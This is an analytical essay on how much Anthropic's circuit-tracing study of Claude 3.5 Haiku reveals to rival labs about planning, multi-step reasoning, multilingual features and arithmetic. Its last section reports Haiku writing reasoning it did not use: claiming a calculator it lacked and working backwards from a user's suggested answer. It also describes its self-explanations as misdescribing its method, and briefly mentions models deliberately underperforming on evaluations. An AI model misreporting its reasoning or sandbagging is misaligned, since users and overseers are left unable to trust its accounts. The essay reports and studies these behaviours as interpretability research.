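# What Published Circuit Studies Reveal About a Language Model's Capabilities

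## Circuit studies and what counts as a capability signal

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developer doesn't write the procedures it uses to rhyme, translate or answer a question. These procedures form during training, which adjusts an enormous number of internal parameters until the program predicts text well, and nobody can read them directly from the parameters. A circuit study recovers some of these procedures by tracing the internal steps a model takes to turn a prompt into an output.

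In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a large circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports, among other findings, that when the model writes rhyming verse, it often has candidate rhyme words active before it begins the line that will end in one of them.

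A rival laboratory reading this study would learn something about how Haiku rhymes, at least on the prompts that Anthropic's researchers examined. It would already have known that Haiku could rhyme, since anyone could ask for a couplet. It is hard to say whether the laboratory would also learn how strong the model is, where it will fail, or how Anthropic trained it. That depends on how much trust the method deserves and on what the laboratory already believed.

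### How researchers trace a circuit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, divides this kind of reverse engineering into three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check whether the description is right.

Breaking the network into parts is difficult. Models like Haiku alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), banks of artificial neurons that process the information at each position. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Instead of studying neurons individually, researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for a recognisable concept,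 such as "Texas".

Anthropic's researchers find features with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that learns to imitate part of the model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from an older tool, the sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a snapshot of the model's activity. A transcoder learns to turn an MLP layer's input into its output, so it can replace the layer. Training penalises differences between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output, and it also penalises having many features active at once. The second penalty pushes the transcoder towards using a few features at a time, each of which may have a readable meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a "cross-layer" version, in which a feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of every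 MLP from that layer onward. Their largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing a language model's MLPs with a transcoder produces a replacement model, which is made of parts that people can label but only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had removed the easy ones. To close the gap, researchers correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. They add error terms, which make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt, and freeze the attention patterns at those of the original model. The corrected version matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on the input for which it was built.

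From the patched version they compute an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on that prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The strength of an arrow from a source feature to a target feature is a simple product:

influence = activity of the source × weight of the connection

Because the researchers freeze everything nonlinear between features, the input to any feature is exactly the sum of its incoming arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the minor ones, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

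A researcher then labels each important feature by hand, based on the passages of text that activate it most and the tokens it pushes the model towards. Next, the researcher groups features that do the same job. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues give the small 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a fictional organisation, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each for a different spelling or context. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three go into one group. In the diagram, the groups for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed a group for "say this letter in this position", and these feed a group for "say DAG".

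Grouping features takes judgement and a lot of labour. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it but found no method good enough for everything they wanted to show. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is a later attempt to reduce this labour. The labels are also coarser than the features. When Ameisen's team collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, so a group labelled "say during" would combine several narrower features.

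The researchers now have a hypothesis, which they test by intervening on the original model's internal state. They suppress, add or swap features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In the acronym case, they set each group's activity to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for "say DA_", roughly as the diagram implied. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which guards against choosing them to fit the results. They also put most weight on changes in what the model writes, since some of the internal changes follow automatically from how they carry out the intervention.

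Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence that graphs assign between pairs of features with the effect of switching off the upstream feature. They found a respectable rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph orders every effect correctly. The claims tested in the case studies are fairly coarse, though. Researchers usually change several features together, at whichever layer gives the largest effect, and check whether the effects go in the right direction.

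Probing takes less work and doesn't require a transcoder. A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a model's internal state. A researcher could train one to guess, from the model's state at the end of the first line, which word will end the second. If the guesses were right, the information would be present in the state, but the model might not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activity with no causal connection to the output. Probes also find only what researchers thought to look for. A claim of planning therefore has to meet a stricter standard. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation* summarises a study of rhyme by Hanna and Ameisen, who set two conditions for such a claim. The internal representation has to predict the word before the model emits it, and it has to help cause the word. A probe can test the first condition,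 but testing the second requires an intervention.

### What a graph leaves out

An attribution graph describes the stand-in, and the original model may reach the same output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example. On a prompt that pairs Copenhagen with its country, a transcoder trained layer by layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other across the network's layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. The result is easier to read, but if the real model does contain the chain, it is wrong about the mechanism. In a broader test, the team made the same change inside the patched stand-in and inside the real model. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies compounded with every further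 layer.

The March 2025 method also takes attention patterns as given, so its graphs show that information moved from one token to another but not why. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, which is what it needed to explain. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns through features and add the explanation to the graphs, so this is a limitation of the early method and need not be permanent.

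Ameisen and colleagues call the activity that the transcoder fails to copy "dark matter". For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero is a perfect copy. Error terms add the missing activity back to the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. The researchers can usually work around these nodes. But when Haiku refused a scrambled request for password-stealing software, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the team could not trace where the refusal came from. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which similar errors weakened a larger model. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, its text prediction dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

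Published circuit studies also select their cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as existence proofs from an admittedly biased sample, so each case shows that a mechanism operated on a particular prompt but doesn't show how often it operates elsewhere. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), which announced a public code library, fairly states that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

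That library works on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Haiku's parameters are private, so a rival cannot redraw the rhyme graph, try it on fifty more poems, or look at the prompts for which the graph made no sense. For a closed model, outsiders see only the cases the developer chooses to publish.

### Three tests for a capability signal

A capability signal is information in a publication that should change an outsider's estimate of what a model can do or how its developer made it. A striking result can attract a lot of attention without giving a careful reader reason to change that estimate. To count as a signal, a finding must be more likely for some models than for others, add to what benchmarks and ordinary use already show, and be something a rival can act on.

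Intelligence analysts have worked on the first of these for decades under the name of diagnosticity. A high temperature tells a doctor that a patient is ill and says little about which illness, because so many illnesses cause one; the example comes from *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter on method written for such analysts. The arithmetic is short. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article from his time as an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, gives it in the form

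revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis holds, divided by how probable it is if the other holds. If an analyst thinks troop movements at a border twice as likely before a war as in peace, the ratio is 2/1 and the odds of war double.

The same reasoning applies to the planned rhymes, as an example with invented numbers shows. A rival thinks it equally likely that Anthropic has a special training technique that makes its models plan ahead and that it trained Haiku in the ordinary way. If planned rhymes turn up eight times as often in specially trained models as in ordinary ones, the finding raises the rival's belief in a special technique from 50% to 89%, or odds of 8 to 1. If ordinary training produces planned rhymes just as often, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50%. The published finding is the same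 in both cases, so the rival also needs to know how often other models plan rhymes, which can't be learned from studying a single model.

| Belief before | What the rival sees | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A finding eight times likelier under the hypothesis | 8 | 89% |
| 50% | A finding equally likely either way | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | A finding eight times likelier under the hypothesis | 8 | 47% |
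| 90% | A finding eight times likelier under the hypothesis | 8 | 99% |
| 50% | Silence, from a method that detects a quarter of real abilities | 0.75 | 43% |

*All figures are invented for illustration.*

The quality of the method affects the same ratio. Suppose the question is now whether the model has some ability at all, and that circuit studies detect the ability in one in four cases where it is present. If a graph alone also suggests the ability in one in eight cases where it is absent, the ratio is only 2, and even odds become a probability of 67%. If follow-up interventions reduce those false alarms to one in 32, the ratio is 8 and the probability rises to 89%. A graph backed by successful interventions therefore deserves much more weight than a graph without them, even if the two diagrams look equally convincing.

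The absence of a published finding is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the method detects a present ability 25% of the time and never reports an absent one, a rival will see no finding 75% of the time when the ability is present and every time when it is absent. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, which lowers the rival's estimate that the ability is present from 50% to 43%. This assumes the developer publishes everything it finds. If it publishes half, the estimate falls only to 47%. The 25% is chosen for convenience. It equals the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, but that is a rate per prompt, and nobody has measured a detection rate per ability. The chapter on competing hypotheses suggests asking why expected evidence is missing: perhaps the thing has not happened, nobody can normally observe it, someone is concealing it, or nobody looked.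 All four are possible for a commercial laboratory. Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar view about safety. They write that if they used their methods to look for a dangerous mechanism and found none, that would probably justify only "a very modest update".

Whether a finding adds anything depends on what the rival can already learn, mostly from benchmarks and from using the product. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score shows how often a model succeeded on those tasks under those conditions, and it can be compared with the score of any other model run the same way. It does not show how the model got its answers, which matters once the tasks change. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Such a classifier could do very well on anglers' photographs and presumably much worse on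 fish in a river, and the score would give no warning of this. Testing from outside can also miss things a model might do. Sharkey and colleagues note that a model may deliberately underperform on an evaluation, which would look like inability in the score.

A rival can in principle learn things from circuit studies that it cannot learn from scores, but how much more it learns depends on the case. If planning improves a model's couplets, a rival can see most of that improvement by reading a few hundred of them. Neither the couplets nor a circuit graph of one couplet shows whether the same mechanism would help with a legal argument or a long program.

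A rival that already knows from scores and use that a model is strong should ask how likely a circuit finding is in a strong ordinary model compared with a strong unusual one. If it compares against a weak model and multiplies that ratio on top of the benchmark evidence, it counts the same strength twice, an error Zlotnick discusses under nonindependence. Suppose a large country has spent months threatening a small neighbour. By the time its troops move towards the border, the analyst has already stopped believing that nothing is going on and is choosing between an invasion and a forceful bluff. Troop movements are almost as likely under the bluff, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the news changes little. Six months earlier, the same news would have changed the analyst's estimate a lot.

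The last test is whether a rival would do something differently because of the finding, such as copy a training method, write prompts that exploit a weakness, move researchers onto a new problem, or revise its guess about when the other company will release something. The finding that Haiku chooses rhyme words early could pass the other two tests and still leave a rival with little to do, because a graph shows a finished mechanism but not the data or training steps that produced it. By contrast, if a report showed that a model checks contracts by looking only at the first page, a rival could immediately write a two-page contract that exposes the weakness and show it to customers.

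A rival laboratory can look for almost any published mechanism in its own models. Anthropic's library is public, and a laboratory always has the parameters of its own models, so it can train transcoders on them and see whether the same features appear. The laboratory learns mostly about its own model this way, but the result also adds one case toward estimating how often ordinary models do the same thing, a rate that was missing from the rhyme example.

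Publication delay makes a circuit study less useful as a signal of a developer's current capabilities. Zlotnick observed that a hypothesis about current Soviet policy changes slightly within a month, so evidence for it gradually becomes less relevant. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and published its circuit study of the model five months later. A rival who read the study the day it appeared was learning about a model that customers were already using, and could only guess how much of it applied to whatever Anthropic was training by then.

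## Planning, multi-step reasoning and shared concepts found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Customers could already see Claude 3.5 Haiku rhyme, answer factual questions, work in several languages and add. On 27 March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a study of how the model did each of these on particular prompts. They drew the graphs with the 30-million-feature transcoder, then tested them by intervening on Haiku itself. Each case is useful to a rival only to the extent that the graph revealed something a transcript of the same exchange would not.

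### Planning a rhyme

In the poetry case, the prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet that gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write that line by improvising, choosing sensible words one after another and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the ending first and write a line that leads to it. The researchers expected improvisation, and they write in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, that they had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

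The graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model had planned the word in advance. Important parts of the graph were on the line break, a token the model processes before it begins the second line. Features on the "it" of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time. These in turn activated "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features on the line break seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads about rabbits, so their labels don't show that they are a plan. The evidence for planning comes from where they are active and what happens when researchers change them.

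The team changed features on the line break and checked how the second line ended. In one version, they kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and looked only at what the model wrote next. In the other, they let the model write the whole second line, 500 times for each change.

| Change made on the line break | Ending, with "His hunger was like a starving" already written | Last word, with the whole line written afresh |
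|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, then gift, bit and others at 1% each |
| Suppress both, add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |

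These features meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a claim of planning, and Lindsey and colleagues call the behaviour forward planning. The line break is the planning site, the position from which the model plans. When Lindsey and colleagues made the "green" change at other tokens in the couplet, it had no effect on the ending.

The "green" row also gives evidence of backward planning, which means choosing the words that lead up to the planned word so that it fits. When the line is already written up to "starving", the model struggles to get to "green" and produces oddities like "gremlin green". When it writes the line from the start, it ends on "green" 73% of the time, even though the researchers injected the feature at a third of the strength. A second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line, shows one way this could happen. The "rabbit" features on the line break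 feed a group of features that is active before comparisons such as "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model followed "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

The first row shows that Haiku, sampled repeatedly without intervention, ends the line in "rabbit" only about a fifth of the time. The published couplet is the output when the most likely next token is always chosen, and the features on the line break are better described as a set of candidates than as a decision. The interventions were also extreme. The researchers set the suppressed features to minus ten or minus fifteen times their usual peak, so the table shows what these features can do when pushed this hard, which may be more than they do without intervention.

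To check that the result wasn't a fluke of one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, there were presumably 50 cases, two per poem, with 35 successes. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Some of the lines are rather good ("Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit"). One of the printed lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead.

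The 70% figure measures how often the model carries out a plan that someone else inserted. The only figure for how often it forms its own plans is in a side note, where the team says it found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. The team could not tell whether the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other half or Haiku doesn't always plan.

A rival could not have established this planning from the couplets alone. With thousands of second lines, it could have noticed that the ones ending in "rabbit" tend to contain a comparison, but improvisation would produce the same pattern, because a line that already contains "like a starving" is likely to end with an animal. Lindsey and colleagues changed the planned ending before the model had written any of the line, and the middle of the line changed to suit it. This shows that, in these poems,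 the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it.

### Combining facts

Internal multi-step reasoning means combining two or more facts without writing out the steps between them. When tested with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin" with 98% probability. It could reach this answer by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also recall the answer from memory, if a sentence in the training data had linked Dallas and Austin in this way.

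The graph contains the middle step, in which features for Dallas feed a group of features about Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" feed a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together push up "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model still named state capitals, but for the wrong states, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model stopped naming capitals, and the most likely next word became "Texas".

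A stronger test replaces the middle step. The team ran similar prompts about other places, collected the features that played the role of "Texas" in each, and substituted them for the "Texas" features as the model processed the unchanged Dallas prompt.

| Prompt that supplied the features | Group put in place of "Texas" | Injection strength | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
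| The state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| The province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| The country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| The empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

If Haiku had only a stored link from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas with California in the intermediate step should not have produced Sacramento. The last row is the most striking, since few sentences on the internet are likely to have given Constantinople as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The step that finds a capital seems to work for almost any territory, but everything other than a US state needed four times the injection strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for these other territories may fit less naturally into the circuit this prompt activates.

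The graph also contains an arrow that runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin", bypassing Texas, so the model seems to use a memorised association alongside the two-step route. It is hard to say how much each contributes. Suppressing the Texas group cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to about 6%, but the remaining 6% doesn't measure the shortcut's contribution, because suppression this strong pushes against "Austin" as well as removing support for it.

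The shortcut matters more for estimating Haiku's abilities than its size suggests, because a correct answer to a two-step question looks the same whether the model combined facts or remembered a pairing. The mixture probably varies from question to question, so a score on well-known two-step questions is weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears. The Dallas graph shows that Haiku can combine facts, but also that some of its success on such questions may come from remembered pairings.

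A medical case has the same structure. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asks which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku answers "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions. In the graph, the features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure, feed a group for preeclampsia, which in turn feeds features for other symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders are also active, as an alternative diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia group, Haiku's answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disorders.

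Right after its answer, Haiku writes a rationale that names preeclampsia, so any user can see the diagnosis. But the output doesn't show whether the diagnosis led to the question or the model added it afterwards as a justification. The intervention shows that, in this case, the diagnosis came first.

### One concept, several languages

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same request in three languages: `The opposite of "small" is "`, `Le contraire de "petit" est "`, and the Chinese equivalent. It answers "large", "grand" and the Chinese word for "big", mostly using one mechanism for all three languages. The graphs share a group for smallness, a group for "antonym" and a group that pushes towards "large". A smaller language-specific part detects which language the text is in and determines the word.

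Many of the features in the common groups are language-shared, meaning they are active for the same concept in several languages. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. So most of these features are present in every language, but which of them matter most to the answer varies quite a bit.

Each intervention changes one of three parts of the request: the operation (find the opposite), the concept it applies to (small) or the language.

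- To change the operation, the researchers took "synonym" features from an English prompt and swapped them in for the "antonym" ones. Haiku then gave "little" in English, the start of "minuscule" in French and a word for "tiny" in Chinese. This needed six times the features' normal activity.
- To change the thing, they swapped the features for size on the word "small" for features of heat, again taken from an English prompt. Haiku answered with the word for "cold" in each language, at only one and a half times normal activity.
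- To change the language, they swapped the early features that register which language the text is in. The English prompt produced the Chinese word for "big", the Chinese prompt produced "grand", and the French prompt produced "big".

The best evidence of sharing here is that the English features also work in Chinese text, which shows that the model uses the same machinery for both languages rather than similar machinery for each. The account has a gap, because the step from "antonym" to "large" seems to work by changing where the model's attention goes, which the method takes as given. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample that exposes a weakness of their analysis.

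English also has a special position. The shared "say large" features promote English words more strongly than French or Chinese ones, which depend more on an extra layer of language-specific features. The features for an English opening quotation mark work largely by suppressing other features that suppress "large". The researchers conclude that the concepts are multilingual and English is the default output. A rival might take this as a hint that Haiku is a little worse in other languages, but the case study did not measure accuracy by language.

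To get beyond a handful of prompts, the team ran paragraphs on many topics, with translations that Claude had produced, through Haiku and through the small 18-layer research model. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they computed

overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in either text

and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If translation makes no difference to which features are active, the result is 1. Sharing was low in the first and last layers, where a model has to deal with actual words, and higher in the middle. Haiku shared more than the small model did. The difference was most notable between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet, and smaller between English and French, where both models already shared a lot. Anthropic summarises this as Haiku sharing "more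 than twice the proportion" of its features between languages. That can't describe every pair equally well.

This finding comes closest in the study to a measure of capability, and Lindsey and colleagues do suggest that general representations go with more capable models. But the comparison covers only two models, which differ in more than size. Each also needed its own transcoder. Transcoders sometimes split one concept into several narrower features, and a split along language lines would make a model look less multilingual than it is. That could affect the two models differently. The evidence supports a claim about as strong as the one Willison (2025) made in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog note posted on the day of publication under Anthropic's own title, where he wrote that the similar circuits were "hinting at" an intriguing level of generalisation.

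Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it when writing in another, and the features shared across languages give outsiders a reason to expect this. If it holds, a developer could improve a model's Chinese partly by training it on more English. But shared features don't prove that knowledge transfers. Testing for transfer would mean teaching a model a new fact in one language and asking about it in another. Anthropic could do this far more directly than a rival using the product, because it has the model's parameters.

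### Adding two numbers

Asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95, and the graph shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 combining into a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeding a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues identified the roles of such features by plotting each one's activity over 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, so this part of the account rests on much more than one prompt.

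When asked how it got the answer, Haiku says that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it bears little resemblance to the one in the graph. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about a model's methods by asking it.

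The last-digit feature was also active in text with no plus sign. It appeared in a table of costs that rose by a regular step, and in a table of astronomical observations, just before the end time of a measurement that began at minute 6, lasted 38 or 39 minutes and ended at minute 45. The team traced it most closely in a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to complete the year. *Polymer*'s first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph shows the features for adding 6 and 9 active alongside features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0.

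In this example, Haiku normally completes the year as 1995 with 98.6% probability. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" features made 1997 (55%) and 1993 (22%) the most likely completions, both close to the right year but with the wrong last digit. Replacing those features with "9 plus 9" features shifted the answer to 1998 (67%), since 9 and 9 make 18. The interventions seem to have changed the exact calculation of the last digit while leaving the rough calculation of the year intact.

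The features also serve as intermediate steps. Haiku correctly evaluates the Python expression `(4 + 5) * 3` as 27, even though a "4 plus 5" feature directly promotes the wrong answer, 9. Other features represent that the sum still has to be multiplied, and they help pass the 9 on to a "3 times 9" feature. One feature appears to mark the 9 as an intermediate result and make the model less likely to output it, but its effect in the graph is weak and it may not matter.

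A rival would learn more about whether Haiku can add by testing it on ten thousand sums than by studying the graph. But the graph shows that one mechanism handles sums, tables and bibliographies, which makes it likelier that the ability will appear in untested contexts. If the rough calculation can fail separately from the one for the last digit, its errors should often leave the answer off by exactly ten. This is a guess from the mechanism, but someone with access to the model could easily test it on longer numbers, where mistakes are presumably more common. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how these findings extend to longer problems and how accuracy relates to the structure of the circuits.

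### From a traced prompt to an ability

The study is not quite consistent about how far its findings reach. In the introduction, Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps. In the discussion of limits, they write that their results are "only claims about specific examples". They add that planning in poems is probably more widespread than the cases they show, but that they don't mean to claim so. A rival should rely on the more modest statement because of how the examples were chosen.

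The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these were not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method tends to fail, among other cases, on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, on answers whose reasoning runs over several sentences so that no single word is crucial, on long chains of internal steps, and on obscure names or garbled language for which the transcoder has learned no features. That leaves short prompts about familiar things with one-word answers. A laboratory assessing a competitor mostly wants to know about long programs, long documents and unusual problems, and the method could not have found evidence about those however good Haiku was at them.

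Selecting which examples to publish weakens the evidence even within short prompts. Suppose one model plans the rhyme in 5% of its couplets and another plans it in 95%. A research team tries 50 couplets on each and publishes its best case. The team has a 92% chance of finding at least one planned rhyme in the first model and is almost certain to find one in the second. By the same odds calculation as before, the published couplet has a likelihood ratio of about 1.08 between the two models, so a reader who began at even odds should end up only 52% confident that it came from the second. Lindsey and colleagues' side note that they found planned words in about half of their poems is far more informative to a rival, since a model that planned 5% of the time would hardly ever produce that result.

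Finding a mechanism does not show that the model is reliable, because the model can have the mechanism and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly for some other reason. In another of the medical prompts, a 45-year-old man has worsening fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and Haiku says to ask about chest pain. The question is sensible because it helps to tell heart failure from a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. But the features for the blockage receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other. They had found clear steps from symptoms to diagnosis to question on the preeclampsia prompt, and a reader who had seen only that graph would have expected the same here.

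Turning such cases into rates would take a lot of labour. Anthropic estimates that understanding one circuit takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At two hours each, reading the graphs of 400 couplets would take one person 20 working weeks, and if only about a quarter of the graphs were informative, most of that time would produce no explanation. The study's broader measurements don't require anyone to read graphs. A program can check which word a line ends in, or count the features that are active on both a paragraph and its translation, which let the team cover 25 poems, 10,000 sums and a collection of translated texts. These measurements can show how often an implanted plan takes effect or how much the features active in two languages overlap, but not how often Haiku uses the mechanism on its own or how often its answer is right when it does.

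## Weaknesses found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The study that found planned rhymes in Haiku also traced three of the model's failures. Haiku sometimes writes out reasoning it didn't use, sometimes invents a fact about a person whose name it recognises, and misdescribes how it adds. A rival could have caught the first two by using the product and checking its answers, so for those the study contributes the cause. Knowing the cause is useful if it helps a rival find the next failure.

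### Written reasoning that doesn't match the computation

Models often do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. Readers naturally assume this text records how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the text with the graph on three arithmetic prompts.

In one example, Haiku needs the square root of 0.64. It writes 0.8, and the graph shows it computing the square root of 64, so the written step matches a real one. In another, it needs cos(23423), which it can't work out directly, and writes that it used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a computation that their method misses, such as a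 bias towards common cosine values. Such a bias would help the guess a little, since about 29% of random angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9.

In the third prompt, Haiku has to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5, and the user mentions having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku writes that the cosine is 0.8. The graph traces this number to the user's 4 and to features for dividing by 5, so the model worked backwards from the suggested answer. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is wrong but close enough to be plausible. Haiku actually calculated the same intermediate value in the square root problem, so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it was calculated or worked backwards.

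When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's answer moved away from 0.8. They then tested the explanation without touching the model's internals, by varying the user's suggested answer in both problems. If Haiku derives the cosine from the user's suggestion, a different suggestion should change its reasoning on that problem but leave the square root the same. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the user's answer. On the square root problem, it got 8 from 64 every time and finished with the correct answer, after some second-guessing.

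Anyone with access to Haiku could have run this second test. A rival who saw that suggesting 4 produced a cosine of 0.8 and suggesting 3 produced one near 0.6 would have guessed, without a graph, that the model was working backwards from the suggestion. The graph gave the researchers a reason to try the test and separate evidence that the suggestion caused the cosine value.

Judging by these two problems, Haiku seems to follow a suggested answer when it can't do the calculation and ignore the suggestion when it can. A rival could find more failures by collecting problems that Haiku gets wrong unaided, such as multiplying two six-digit numbers, and attaching a wrong answer to each. Suggesting 8 for the cosine problem would be a harder test, because that answer requires a cosine of 1.6 and no cosine is greater than 1.

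Two problems are weak evidence for a general rule, though. Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they began with a clear guess about what they would find. They also can't explain why Haiku attends to the suggestion, because their method takes attention patterns as given. A rival would need to know this to predict which suggestions work, such as whether a stranger's is as persuasive as a professor's.

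Companies can compare models on this weakness without examining their internals. In April 2025, Anthropic published such a test of its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers added hints to test questions and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%.

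These percentages are hard to compare across studies. Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that such a figure isn't an objective property of a model, because it changes with the classifier used to judge whether the model acknowledged a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one classifier rated 69.7% of reasoning as faithful overall and another rated 82.6%. Simple keyword matching in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Some newer products show users only a summary of the thinking, so a rival who compared one of these with a product that shows everything would partly be measuring what each company chooses to display.

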